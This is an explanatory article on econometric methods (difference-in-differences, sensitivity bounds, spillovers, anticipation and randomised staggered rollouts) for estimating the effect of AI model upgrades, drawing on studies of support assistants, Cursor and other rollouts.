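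The first fault also shows that a disturbance can later grow beyond its earlier size. The share of misrouted requests rose by 0.8 percentage points on 5 August and later by a further 15.2 points to its peak. If each misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the first rise lowered the average success rate by 0.16 points and the second by about 3. A relative-magnitude bound based only on the first rise would have needed an M̄ of 19, whatever the loss per request. In practice, the required M̄ would be smaller, because earlier months would contain other, larger disturbances and averaging over a day or a month would reduce the peak. But a bound with M̄ = 1 would have held only if those other disturbances were large enough.

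The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A customer who moved from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 on 29 August would have stopped being exposed to the fault several days before customers who stayed on Sonnet 4. Anyone comparing the two over those days would have mistaken the end of the fault for a benefit of the newer model.

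The third fault, an error in how a compiler translated the model's calculations, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks and probably some requests to two other models. An analyst who knows the dates can leave those days out, but Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), did not give the first fault's dates until 9 September, five weeks after that fault began. The company's evaluations had not detected the decline that users reported, so rerunning them would not have shown how much to subtract.

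### When the records misstate who had the version

Routing can also make the treatment differ from the supplier's records. Suppose the supplier lists all of cohort 1 as upgraded in month 5, but a fifth of the cohort's requests that month go to the old version because the router falls back to it at busy times. A version that adds 6.25 points when it handles every request would produce a coefficient of 5. Early access distorts the baseline. If a fifth of cohort 1's customers already had the version in month 4 and it adds 5 points, the month-4 score is 1 point too high and the month-5 coefficient is 4.

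Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, show that wrong adoption dates generally bias the single regression for staggered data, even when the effect is the same for everyone. They also show bias in estimators designed for effects that vary. They study a computer-based exam system that Indonesia introduced to curb cheating, and estimate that about 15% of schools changed their behaviour before their recorded adoption date in 2018, and up to 30% in 2019.

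To recover the effect at the true date, Augustin and colleagues assume that outcomes would move in parallel under the new treatment as well as without it. They also assume that the chance of a wrong date may vary over time but not between units. An AI supplier may not need either assumption, because it can check its request logs to see which version answered each request.

### Requests that change because the version changed

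What customers ask shifts from month to month, and those shifts also appear in data from before the release. A release can also change the mix of requests if customers learn that the new version handles harder work. Suppose a customer used to send the agent 80 password resets and 20 billing disputes a month. After the upgrade, it sends another 40 billing disputes a month that its staff used to handle.

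| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets resolved | 72 of 80 (90%) | 73.6 of 80 (92%) |
| Billing disputes resolved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| All requests resolved | 80 of 100 (80%) | 106.6 of 140 (76.1%) |

*Invented monthly averages for one customer.*

The overall resolution rate falls by 3.9 points, although the new version is better at both tasks and resolves a third more requests. With the old mix of tasks, the rate would have risen by 4.6 points, to 84.6%. The fall is the release's effect on the recorded rate, including customers' responses to the release, and the rise is its effect on the original work. A supplier that compares versions by quality needs the effect on the original work. To find out how much work the agent takes off customers' staff, a supplier should count resolved requests.

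Holding the mix fixed works only if requests within each category stay equally hard. If staff had kept the hardest billing disputes for themselves, the 40 new ones would be harder than the original 20, and the rise from 40% to 55% would understate the improvement.

### Graders that treat the versions differently

Many suppliers cannot have people check every conversation, so software decides which requests count as resolved. Let *p* be the true share of resolved requests, *a* the share of real successes that the grader passes, and *b* the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The recorded score is:

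*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for both versions, the recorded effect is the true effect multiplied by *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, a true gain of 5 points is recorded as 4.25. The recorded effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign.

The problem is worse if the grader responds to the new version's style. Suppose both versions truly resolve 55% of requests, but the new one describes its failures more confidently, so the grader passes 20% of them instead of 10%. The recorded score rises from 56.75% to 61.25%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. Before the release, both groups used the old version and the grader made the same kinds of mistake on both, so the earlier trends can be perfectly parallel. An M̄ based on those trends therefore can't be used to infer the size of this error.

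Replacing the grader for everyone on the same day can also distort the comparison if the groups start at different levels. Suppose cohort 1 truly resolves 9 percentage points fewer requests than the holdout. A grader with *a* − *b* = 0.85 records a gap of 7.65 points, and a better one with *a* − *b* = 0.95 records 8.55. After the switch from the first to the second, cohort 1 appears to fall another 0.9 points behind, although neither group's performance has changed. If the supplier has replaced graders before, earlier months may show how large these shifts usually are.

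### Effects on customers who are still waiting

There are at least three ways a release can affect customers who did not receive it. In one, the new version needs more computing power and shares servers with the old one, so the holdout may get slower or less reliable service. That lowers the holdout's score and makes the estimate too high. Anthropic's first fault was similar, because servers prepared for a future feature degraded responses for people using the existing product.

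Shared staff can instead make the estimate too low. If one agency manages support for both a cohort 1 customer and a holdout customer, its employees may learn from the new version how to write better help pages and use them for both customers, which improves the holdout's results. The same happens if the supplier uses cohort 1's feedback to repair a search tool that both versions rely on. If the supplier uses that feedback to adjust the new version before cohort 2 receives it, the two cohorts get different treatments under the same name.

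Mealli and Viviens work out what difference-in-differences estimates when any customer may affect any other. They assume that the two groups would have changed in parallel if nobody had received the treatment. The treated group's change is then the common trend plus the total effect on the treated, and the comparison group's change is the common trend plus the spillover. Subtracting gives:

estimate = total effect on the treated − spillover on the comparison group

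An estimate of 5 could mean a total effect of 7 and a spillover of 2, or a total effect of 3 and a spillover of −2. It could also mean that the release lowered cohort 1's score by 1 point and the holdout's by 6. The estimate shows only which group fared better under the release. But if the supplier knows that the release raised the holdout's score, the estimate is a lower bound on the total effect.

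If customers affect only others in their own group, the spillover term is zero and the estimate is the total effect of upgrading the whole cohort. This effect includes what its members learn from one another, so upgrading one customer alone might achieve less. With spillovers between groups, the total effect on cohort 1 also differs from what its customers would experience if everyone upgraded, because nobody would remain on the old version and the load on the servers would be different.

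Spillovers can also grow as the rollout proceeds. Suppose the holdout loses 1 point to slower servers while one cohort has the new version, and 2 points once both have it. Cohort 1's estimates would then be 5 throughout months 5 to 8, even though the total effect was 4 in the first two months and 3 in the next two.

### Measuring who was exposed

The supplier can learn more if it knows how customers' upgrades affect one another. An exposure mapping summarises everyone else's treatment in a quantity such as the share of customers on the same servers who have upgraded. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) uses such a mapping to separate two effects on the treated. The direct effect is that of changing a customer's own version with its exposure held fixed, and the spillover effect is that of changing its exposure with its version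 held fixed.

*Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) describes a result by the econometrician Xu for the case in which customers are either exposed or not. It assumes that trends are parallel among customers with the same exposure. The ordinary estimate then differs from the direct effect by:

(trend of exposed controls − trend of unexposed controls) × (share of treated exposed − share of controls exposed)

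Suppose exposed holdout customers lost 2 points relative to unexposed ones, and 70% of cohort 1 but 20% of the holdout was exposed. The bias is −2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = −1, so an estimate of 5 means a direct effect of 6. The supplier can measure every term in this formula, even though the release caused the disturbance and data from earlier months don't show it. But it needs some unexposed holdout customers, and there are none if all customers share one pool of servers.

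In a staggered rollout, spillovers from earlier cohorts may affect a later cohort before it upgrades. Cohort 2 lost a point relative to the holdout in month 5, when cohort 1 upgraded. So far that loss has counted as ordinary drift. Suppose instead that cohort 1's release slowed the servers cohort 2 used, but only for the old version. In month 7, cohort 2 would then have scored 61 without any rollout, and 60 if only cohort 1 had upgraded. It actually scored 65, so the total effect of the rollout on cohort 2 is 4 points, and the effect of its own upgrade, given that cohort 1 had already upgraded, is 5.

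### Whether the bounds can cover spillovers

In *Big Wins, Small Net Gains*, Arroyo (2025) suggests that Rambachan and Roth's bounds can also guard against spillovers. The study uses quarterly data from Puerto Rico's 78 municipalities to measure how employment changes when an industry first arrives or expands sharply in one of them. The direct effect, summed over that quarter and the next 16, is 2.317 log points. Under a smoothness bound with M = 0.10, the lower limit stays above 1.40. Arroyo, citing Xu, interprets this as a check on both parallel trends and the exposure mapping.

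That interpretation is correct if the smoothness bound holds for the differential trend and the spillover together. The earlier quarters give little reason to believe this, because a spillover from an industry's arrival starts when the industry arrives. In the invented rollout, if the release immediately lowered the holdout's outcome by 3 points, the combined path would jump by 3 in month 5. The smoothness bound M would have to be at least 3 to allow that jump, but an M of 1 is enough for the months before the release.

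Arroyo's estimates suggest that spillovers do not change smoothly over time. In the first five quarters, an extra quarter of full exposure to neighbouring municipalities' entries raised employment in the same industry by 0.84 log points. Between 9 and 16 quarters after entry, the estimate was −0.33. The reversal is uncertain because the interval that allows for correlation between nearby places runs from about −1.18 to 0.51.

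The reported range is also far narrower than M = 0.10 would normally give. Over 17 quarters, a smoothness bound allows departures from a straight line that sum to 969 × M, or about 97 log points if M is in log points. Arroyo's lower limit falls by only about 0.9, which corresponds to an M of roughly 0.001. The paper describes M as a number of standard deviations, so the reader cannot judge how much drift or spillover the range allows.

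Arroyo also applies the bounds only to the direct effect. A separate model estimates the combined direct and spillover effect over the same period at 0.104 log points, with a standard error of 0.965. A supplier in the same position might show that the version helped cohort 1 without knowing whether the release helped its customers as a whole.

### Customers who react before the upgrade

Anticipation differs from the other disturbances because it can appear before the release. Fenaroli writes the effect in the first treated period as:

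ATT = θ + φ − δ

Here θ is the difference-in-differences estimate, and φ and δ are defined as above. If neglected help pages lower cohort 1's outcome by a point in month 4, φ is −1. With θ = 5 and δ = 0, the effect is 5 − 1 − 0 = 4.

We cannot observe φ directly in the earlier months, because each change in the pre-trend is the sum of a change in the differential trend and a change in anticipation. Cohort 1 kept pace with the holdout in month 4, which is consistent with no drift and no anticipation, but also with an underlying gain of 1 point that anticipation exactly offset.

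To compute Fenaroli's joint bounds, the analyst therefore chooses a range for anticipation, subtracts each value in that range from the pre-trend to find the underlying drift, and applies the relative-magnitude bound to that drift. The table shows this calculation for cohort 1, assuming that anticipation was possible only in month 4.

| Anticipation in month 4 | Largest earlier drift | Effect in month 5 with M̄ = 1 | Breakdown value of M̄ |
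|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [4, 6] | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | [3, 5] | 4 |
| −2 | 2 | [1, 5] | 1.5 |

*New calculation for the invented rollout, using Fenaroli's formulas.*

In the last row, anticipation weakens the conclusion in two ways. It lowers the centre of the range from 5 to 3, and it implies that the groups were drifting apart by 2 points in month 4, which makes larger drift plausible later. If the supplier knows only that anticipation was between −1 and 0, the set is [3, 6]. In later months, the correction for anticipation stays the same while drift accumulates. With φ = −1, the breakdown value in month 8 is 1, compared with 1.25 without anticipation.

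If the supplier announced the upgrade on a clear date, the pre-trend before that date contains only drift. Fenaroli assumes that drift between announcement and treatment was no larger than the largest change before the announcement, and attributes the rest of the pre-trend to anticipation. If cohort 1 learned of its upgrade at the end of month 3, the largest change before then was 1 point. Anticipation in month 4 was then between −1 and 1, and the set with M̄ = 1 is [3, 7].

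Fenaroli applies the procedure to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the US public health insurance programme for older people. Congress passed the law in 2003, but coverage began only in January 2006, so people had reason to delay buying medicines. Fenaroli compares drug spending at ages 65 to 70 with spending at ages 60 to 64. If we assume no anticipation, the finding that spending rose in 2006 has a breakdown value of about 1.97.

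The procedure implies that anticipation lowered spending in each of the two years before coverage began, by between 0.27 and 0.50 times the largest change in the pre-trend. Over that range, the breakdown value falls to between about 1 and 1.6. The conclusion therefore still holds at M̄ = 1, though only barely at one end of the range. These point estimates do not account for sampling error.

The analyst can instead assume that anticipation is a fixed proportion of the effect, *k* × ATT. With no differential trend, the effect is θ/(1 − *k*). For cohort 1, *k* = −0.25 gives 5/1.25 = 4, the same answer as φ = −1. But the breakdown value for a positive effect stays at 5 instead of falling to 4, because under this assumption a version with no effect causes no anticipation.

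The choice of *k* does matter for conclusions about the size of an effect. In a study of New York school funding, Fenaroli asks whether extra money for public schools reduced the number of private schools by less than 0.1 per neighbourhood on average. The breakdown value falls from about 1.3 without anticipation to 0.52 if anticipation could be up to 30% of the effect.

Treating anticipation as a proportion of the effect makes sense if customers can predict their gains. That assumption is doubtful for an AI release, because customers respond to what the supplier has promised. An announcement may lead them to hold back difficult requests for a month, even if the new version turns out to be no better.

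The comparison group can also anticipate treatment. Fenaroli compares each cohort only with units that are never treated, and assumes that those units don't expect treatment. Cohort 2, however, knows that it will be upgraded in month 7. The point it lost in month 5 could have been due to anticipation of that upgrade, in which case using cohort 2 as a control would make cohort 1's estimate too high.

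Fenaroli also assumes that there are no spillovers, while Mealli and Viviens assume that there is no anticipation. A supplier that suspects both spillovers and anticipation has to correct for each. If cohort 1 lost a point in month 4 while waiting, and the holdout then lost a point because of the release, the total effect on cohort 1 in month 5 is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, even if the underlying trends are parallel.

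## What studies of actual AI rollouts report

Several studies measure what happens when people first get an AI tool, and some follow staggered rollouts over many months. None bounds the effect of replacing one AI version with another across customer cohorts. The analysis of Google's search summaries and Wikipedia traffic uses relative-magnitude bounds, but it concerns the launch of a new feature. The rollout studies still show how companies choose who goes first, how much the choice of estimator matters and how wide a bound might be.

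### A chat assistant for 5,172 support workers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studies a business-software company that gave some of its customer-support workers a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant suggests replies and links to technical documents, and the worker decides whether to use them. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, mostly in the Philippines, between September 2019 and June 2021. The main outcome is the number of problems a worker resolves per hour.

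After a small pilot in August 2020, most of the rollout took place that autumn and winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people ran them. The company also had a fixed budget for licences, so new workers got access only when others with access left. Managers in each office decided who attended which session. Employees of the AI supplier said that managers split each team across sessions so that customers would not face long waits. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had access in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021.

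Managers split up their teams to avoid long waits, but that doesn't explain how they chose which members to send first. Workers who later got access already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. A constant gap causes no bias, but this one suggests that selection was not random. To choose a bound, an analyst would need to know whether managers looked at recent results and, if so, which months they looked at.

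Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this by predicting each worker's start date from when the first member of that worker's team got access. The estimate no longer depends on which individuals a manager favoured, but it still requires early and late teams to have parallel trends. The estimated gain rises from 0.30 to 0.55 resolutions per hour, which gives no sign that managers' choice of individuals inflated the main result.

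### Estimates from 11% to 29%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main estimate, from a two-way fixed effects regression, is that access to the AI system raised resolutions per hour by 0.30, or 15% of the average before access. They also report results from four estimators designed for staggered rollouts.

| Estimator | Gain per hour | 95% interval | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille | 0.219 | 0.137 to 0.302 | 11 |
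| Two-way fixed effects | 0.296 | 0.233 to 0.360 | 15 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.489 | 0.374 to 0.605 | 25 |
| Sun–Abraham | 0.521 | 0.337 to 0.705 | 26 |
| Imputation | 0.576 | 0.438 to 0.714 | 29 |

*Estimated gain in problems resolved per hour. Percentages use the average of 1.97 before access.*

All five estimates are clearly positive, but the largest is more than twice the smallest and their intervals do not overlap, so the size of the gain is less certain than the headline suggests. The agreement on direction is not evidence for parallel trends, because all of these methods assume them.

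Most of the gain came from speed. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed. In the event-study plot, which covers ten months before access and five after, productivity jumps in the first month, rises slightly in the second and then stays level. The study reports no joint test of the pre-access coefficients and no bounds on drift after access.

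Spillovers could also have inflated the estimate. The company gave each chat to whichever worker was available, so workers who finished faster with the assistant may have taken chats that would otherwise have gone to colleagues without it. If those colleagues then handled fewer chats per hour, the difference between the groups overstates the benefit. Workers could have competed for chats in this way even though, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, they work individually.

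### Larger gains for weaker and newer workers

The weakest fifth of workers, judged by their results before access, resolved 0.53 more problems per hour, a gain of 36%. The strongest fifth gained almost nothing, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Less experienced workers also gained more. Workers who got access in their first month gained 0.71 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained 0.03. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

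Some of the difference by skill could be due to luck. The ranking uses the three months before access, so a worker who had an unlucky quarter counts as weak and would probably have improved anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by plotting productivity for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds, and it rose in all three. They argue that if luck had driven the results, the strongest third would have declined. But a gain from the assistant could have hidden such a decline, so the plot cannot show how much luck contributed.

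An experiment at Alibaba avoids this problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the company randomly assigned its chat support workers to work with or without a generative AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher customer ratings. Ratings rose more for workers who had lower ratings before the experiment, and chat times fell mainly among weaker workers. Regression to the mean would affect both randomly assigned groups equally, so it cannot explain the pattern.

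The result for new workers has a different weakness, because those who got access in their first month on the job have almost no earlier record. The estimated gain is largest for these workers, but they have no pre-trend on which to base a bound.

### What happened when the assistant failed

In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, occasional outages left workers without AI suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. If workers had learned from the assistant, they should have stayed faster during these outages. The study found no clear improvement during outages in the first few weeks after workers got access, but in weeks 6 and 7, chats during outages were about 8 minutes shorter than before access. The improvement was greatest among workers who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month. The researchers interpret this as evidence of lasting learning.

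The trends before access make that interpretation less secure. In the outage analysis, seven of the nine coefficients before access are significantly above zero. Chats were 2.1 minutes longer ten weeks before access than in the last week before access, and 3.4 minutes longer among the workers who later followed the suggestions most closely. These workers were already speeding up relative to the comparison.

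Extending the 2.1-minute decline in a straight line would explain about 1.6 of the 7.8 minutes saved in week 6. By week 12 it would predict a saving of 3.0 minutes, more than the 2.0 observed. A steady trend could therefore explain the saving in the last week, but it is hard to attribute the savings in the middle weeks to one. Because outages were rare, the estimates also vary widely, from a saving of 8.7 minutes to a loss of 0.8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that chats during outages may differ from other chats.

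### A rough bound on time saved

The study also gives weekly coefficients for chats outside outages, enough for a rough relative-magnitude bound. The largest week-to-week change before access was 1.18 minutes, from seven weeks before access to six.

| Weeks since access | Change in chat length, minutes | Breakdown value of M̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −4.8 | 1.4 |
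| 3 | −4.4 | 0.9 |
| 12 | −3.5 | 0.2 |

*New calculation from the coefficients in Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ignoring sampling error.*

With M̄ = 1, the conclusion that the assistant shortened chats holds for the first three weeks and then fails, although the estimated effect hardly changes. This is largely because the data are weekly, and the bound lets the groups drift apart by up to another 1.18 minutes each week. A straight line drawn from the first pre-rollout coefficient to the last, and extended to week 12, explains only about 1.0 of the 3.5 minutes saved that week. This line is the better starting point if the main worry is that some workers were gradually learning faster than others.

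Neither calculation replaces a full analysis. Noise probably accounts for part of the 1.18-minute change, and the coefficients pool cohorts whose trends may differ. This regression also leaves out the workers who never got access, so it can use workers who already had the assistant as a comparison group.

A proper analysis would need each monthly cohort's own coefficients, measured against a fixed comparison group, with their variances and covariances. It would also need the number of workers in each cohort, the managers' reasons for the rollout order and the version of the assistant in use each month. Staff turnover would make this difficult, because Liu's cohort method requires a complete record for every worker, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year.

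### Experiments beside observational estimates

In the August 2020 pilot, the company randomly gave the assistant to about half of roughly 50 workers. This could have provided a direct check on the larger rollout, as the experimental benchmark did for the job-training programme, but the data do not show who was in the control group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could identify only the 22 workers who received the assistant, so they compared them with everyone who did not yet have access.

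| Outcome | Pilot workers | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 0.20 (0.09) | 0.30 (0.03) |
| Chat length, minutes | −3.7 (1.0) | −3.7 (0.4) |
| Chats handled per hour | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.37 (0.03) |

*Estimated effects from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with standard errors in brackets.*

The pilot and rollout estimates of time saved per chat are almost identical, and those for problems resolved are compatible. The estimates for chats handled per hour are further apart. The pilot's 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.25, well below the rollout's 0.37. Both columns are difference-in-differences estimates, and the pilot comparison no longer has the benefit of randomisation because it lost its control group. If managers picked unusual workers for the pilot, the 22 may differ from the colleagues they are compared with.

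*Speed at the Cost of Quality* summarises randomised and observational studies of coding assistants. Small randomised experiments with code-completion tools found productivity gains of 21% to 56%, measured by the time taken to finish a task, and field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco found gains of 22% to 36%. Observational estimates are often lower. A difference-in-differences comparison of software packages found 18% more releases in Python than in R after GitHub Copilot became available, and a study of Copilot usage data found 6.5% more accepted code changes per project.

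These figures cannot show how biased the observational methods are, because the studies measured different things. A developer may finish a set exercise much faster while the project as a whole speeds up only a little. Results also depend on the tools and the developers. In a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues, AI tools from early 2025 did not help experienced open-source developers finish real tasks faster.

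### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* also includes its own staggered study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. A project's adoption date is the day it first added a Cursor settings file. The controls are 1,380 projects that never added one, chosen because they used the same programming language as the adopters and had similar activity over the previous six months.

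Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and the speed gains then disappeared. Three estimators all show that projects added more code on average, but their results for code quality differ.

| Outcome | Imputation | Callaway–Sant'Anna | Two-way fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | **+29%** | **+54%** | **+83%** |
| Commits | +3% | −1% | **+18%** |
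| Automated warnings about the code | **+30%** | −10% | **+18%** |
| Code complexity | **+42%** | −4% | **+26%** |

*Average effects of adopting Cursor, from *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. Bold marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.*

The paper's preferred estimates come from imputation, but it advises caution about the findings on quality. It suggests that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method may be too noisy because many monthly cohorts contain fewer than 100 projects. Noise alone does not convincingly explain the difference between the two methods' complexity estimates, since the 95% interval from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method runs from about −23% to +20% and excludes the imputation estimate of 42%.

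The paper's other explanation is that the methods differ in how they handle project characteristics that change over time. The imputation model adjusts for a project's current size, which Cursor may increase. But larger projects tend to be more complex, so this adjustment should lower the estimated effect on complexity, not raise it.

The choice of baseline may matter more. If adopters' code was already becoming more complex relative to the controls' code, imputation would count some of that growth as an effect of Cursor, because its baseline is all the months before adoption. Each cohort's pre-adoption coefficients would show whether this happened.

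All five outcomes in the study passed a joint test of pre-adoption trends under the imputation method. The test covers two to six months before adoption, and the matching had already selected controls with similar activity in those months, so a flat pre-trend in commits is partly a result of the matching. The matching did not directly use complexity or warnings, so it is less likely to have flattened their trends.

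The months before adoption also cannot rule out that developers installed Cursor just as they began a burst of work. Such a burst would raise output for a month or two and then fade, which is the pattern the study found. The adoption date makes this problem worse because it is the date of a commit that adds a settings file, so every adopter was active in its first month. The main findings weaken but persist when the analysis keeps only months with at least one commit or at least ten. This restriction addresses inactive projects but not bursts of work in active ones. A relative-magnitude bound would help only if similar bursts had occurred before adoption.

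### An online system for contacting doctors

Some rollouts leave too few periods to support a bound. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Ellis, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) examines askmyGP, an online system that patients in England use to contact their doctors. Medical practices adopted it in waves, though it is a digital service rather than an AI model. Of 6,397 practices, 41 adopted it in the year from March 2019 and 135 in the following year. The rest had not adopted it by February 2022, though some may have used competing systems.

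Adoption appeared to raise antibiotic prescribing slightly, and the effect grew with time. A steady difference in trends would produce the same pattern. Ellis and colleagues describe a check for this, which extends any earlier linear difference between the groups and compares the resulting estimate with the usual one. This is equivalent to a smoothness bound with M = 0.

Yearly data provide almost no pre-adoption changes for that check. The early adopters have only one year of data before adoption, so they have no earlier trend to extend. The late adopters have two years, which give one earlier change. That change ended just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and their first year on the system was the pandemic's first year. With M̄ = 1, the analyst would have to assume that, aside from any effect of the system, the gap between adopters and other practices changed no more during the pandemic than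 in the year before it.

Ellis and colleagues selected their practices using monthly prescribing data from May 2017, which cover at least 22 months before any practice in the study adopted the system. An analyst could use these months to estimate earlier drift, after allowing for seasonal infections, but they contain no event comparable to the pandemic.

### A plan to bound firm-level effects

Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, plans to apply Rambachan and Roth's bounds to Canadian firms. The design compares firms by the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, went to jobs generative AI could assist. So far, Agyekum has tested the design only on synthetic data for 20,000 firms, so the results do not measure AI's actual effect on productivity.

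Here the pandemic came before the treatment, whereas for the late adopters of askmyGP it came after. If the pandemic affected firms with many office jobs differently from others, the largest pre-treatment change could be big enough to make a bound with M̄ = 1 too wide to be useful. The analyst would have to decide whether shocks that large were plausible again after 2022.

On the synthetic data, the usual joint test of earlier trends, with 28 coefficients, has already rejected parallel trends far too often when about 40 industries were treated as the independent units. That is too few units to estimate reliably how 28 sampling errors move together. Agyekum therefore adds a simpler test with one slope for each of four exposure groups. A supplier with 40 large customers and many months of data would have the same problem with the joint test.

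### Replacing a version instead of introducing one

Two of these studies provide some evidence on whether effects differ between versions of an AI system. The supplier of the support assistant updated its model up to once a month, so workers who joined later started on a newer version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar first-month gains among early, middle and late joiners. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* reports broadly similar results for projects that adopted Cursor before and after it gained features for doing tasks autonomously, though the effects on code quality were slightly weaker in the later cohorts.

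Each estimate compares starting to use the tool with not using it, and different workers started on each version, so neither comparison measures the effect of an upgrade. If the workers who stood to gain most from the assistant joined first, a better version could have offset the smaller benefit to later workers and left the estimates equal. Early users also received the later updates, so their results in subsequent months reflect several versions.

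An upgrade will often have a smaller effect than first access, because the old version already provides much of the benefit. Suppose a new version of the support assistant added a fifth of the original gain, or 0.06 resolutions per hour. With the original standard error of 0.033, the 95% interval would run from about −0.005 to 0.125, which includes zero even under exact parallel trends. If the upgrade also saved a fifth as much time per chat, the first-week breakdown value would fall from 3.5 to 0.7.

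The fading effects of an earlier release can also make the bound too wide. Cursor's boost to commits fell from 55% in the first month to 15% in the second. If a supplier released an upgrade in the third month, and its treated and comparison customers had started using the product at different times, a relative-magnitude bound could allow another change as large as that fall. Such a change could easily exceed the effect of the upgrade.

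## Designing a rollout so that a bound can be defended

The researchers who studied real rollouts had to work out afterwards why some people received an AI tool before others. A supplier planning its own release can decide much of this in advance, most effectively by randomizing the order of the waves.

### Random wave order

In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2021) study rollouts in which every way of assigning the start dates to units is equally likely. Past scores and managers' forecasts then don't influence which units start first, so the differential trend is zero on average across the possible assignments. Chance differences between the groups remain, but ordinary confidence intervals account for those, and the supplier doesn't need an M̄ to allow for selection.

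Random order also allows a more precise estimate than difference-in-differences. With two groups and two periods, Roth and Sant'Anna consider estimates of this form:

effect = (treated after − comparison after) − *b* × (treated before − comparison before)

Difference-in-differences sets *b* to 1, and a simple comparison of later scores sets it to 0. If the rollout order is random, the groups have the same expected score before the release, so every fixed *b* gives the right answer on average and the analyst can pick the most precise one. If scores have the same variance in both months and a correlation of ρ between months, and the effect is the same for everyone, the best *b* is ρ. The estimate's variance is then (1 + ρ)/2 times that of difference-in-differences. With ρ = 0.5, difference-in-differences would need a third more customers to be as precise.

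For staggered rollouts, the estimator compares cohorts after treatment and subtracts a weighted combination of the differences between them before either was treated. It estimates the best weights from the data. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that its intervals can be too short if the analyst uses many of these earlier differences with few units.

This estimator is suitable only if the rollout order was really randomised. In the invented rollout, cohort 1 trailed the holdout by 9 points in month 4. The estimated month-5 effect is 5 points with *b* = 1 but only 0.5 points with *b* = 0.5. Large groups in random order would almost never start 9 points apart, so the order was probably not random and the supplier should not use this estimator for that rollout.

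Roth and Sant'Anna apply it to a Chicago police programme that taught officers to act respectfully and neutrally, with training dates assigned at random. The data cover 5,537 officers over 72 months. An earlier study had reported large falls in complaints and use of force, but its analysis contained a statistical error.

| Outcome | Callaway–Sant'Anna | Efficient estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33 to 1) | −5% (−13 to 4) |
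| Sustained complaints | 2% (−75 to 79) | −15% (−33 to 2) |
| Use of force | −25% (−46 to −4) | −18% (−32 to −3) |

*Average effect of training as a percentage of the earlier average, with 95% intervals, from Roth and Sant'Anna.*

The standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, depending on the outcome and which of three ways of averaging was used. The new analysis could rule out falls in complaints larger than 13%, while the old one could rule out only those larger than 33%.

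Some officers may have volunteered for training before their assigned date, and the data record only the date they actually trained. Earlier outcomes were balanced in the main sample, but a test detected an imbalance in use of force when Roth and Sant'Anna added officers from the pilot and special units, who had not followed the random order. A supplier can avoid this doubt by recording both the assigned and the actual upgrade dates and comparing customers by the assigned date. This comparison estimates the effect of offering the upgrade to all customers, including any who upgraded early or declined.

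A supplier with a few large customers can randomize the rollout order separately within size groups, so that the largest accounts do not all start in the same wave. It can also use a permutation test, which reshuffles the start dates many times and counts how often chance alone gives a result as extreme as the real one. This test has the correct error rate for the hypothesis that the version affects no customer, however few customers there are.

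Wave sizes also affect precision. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, find that estimates are most precise when the share of treated units in period *t* of *T* is (2*t* − 1)/(2*T*), or 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% over four months. The formula assumes a constant effect that does not carry over between periods. When effects do carry over, the best design treats fewer units early and more late. Starting with fewer units also suits a supplier worried about releasing a faulty version.

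### What random order leaves open

Randomising the order of upgrades does not remove spillovers, anticipation, or the effects of onboarding and other changes that arrive with the new version. Randomising onboarding independently, among both upgraded and waiting customers, would separate its effect from the version's. Keeping wave dates private until shortly before each upgrade limits anticipation.

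Spillovers are harder to remove by design. In *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022) propose tracking the average outcome of the whole population as a growing random share receives the treatment, then extrapolating to a share of 100%. If customers affect one another only in simple ways, the average follows a low-degree polynomial in the treated share, and the supplier doesn't need to know who affects whom.

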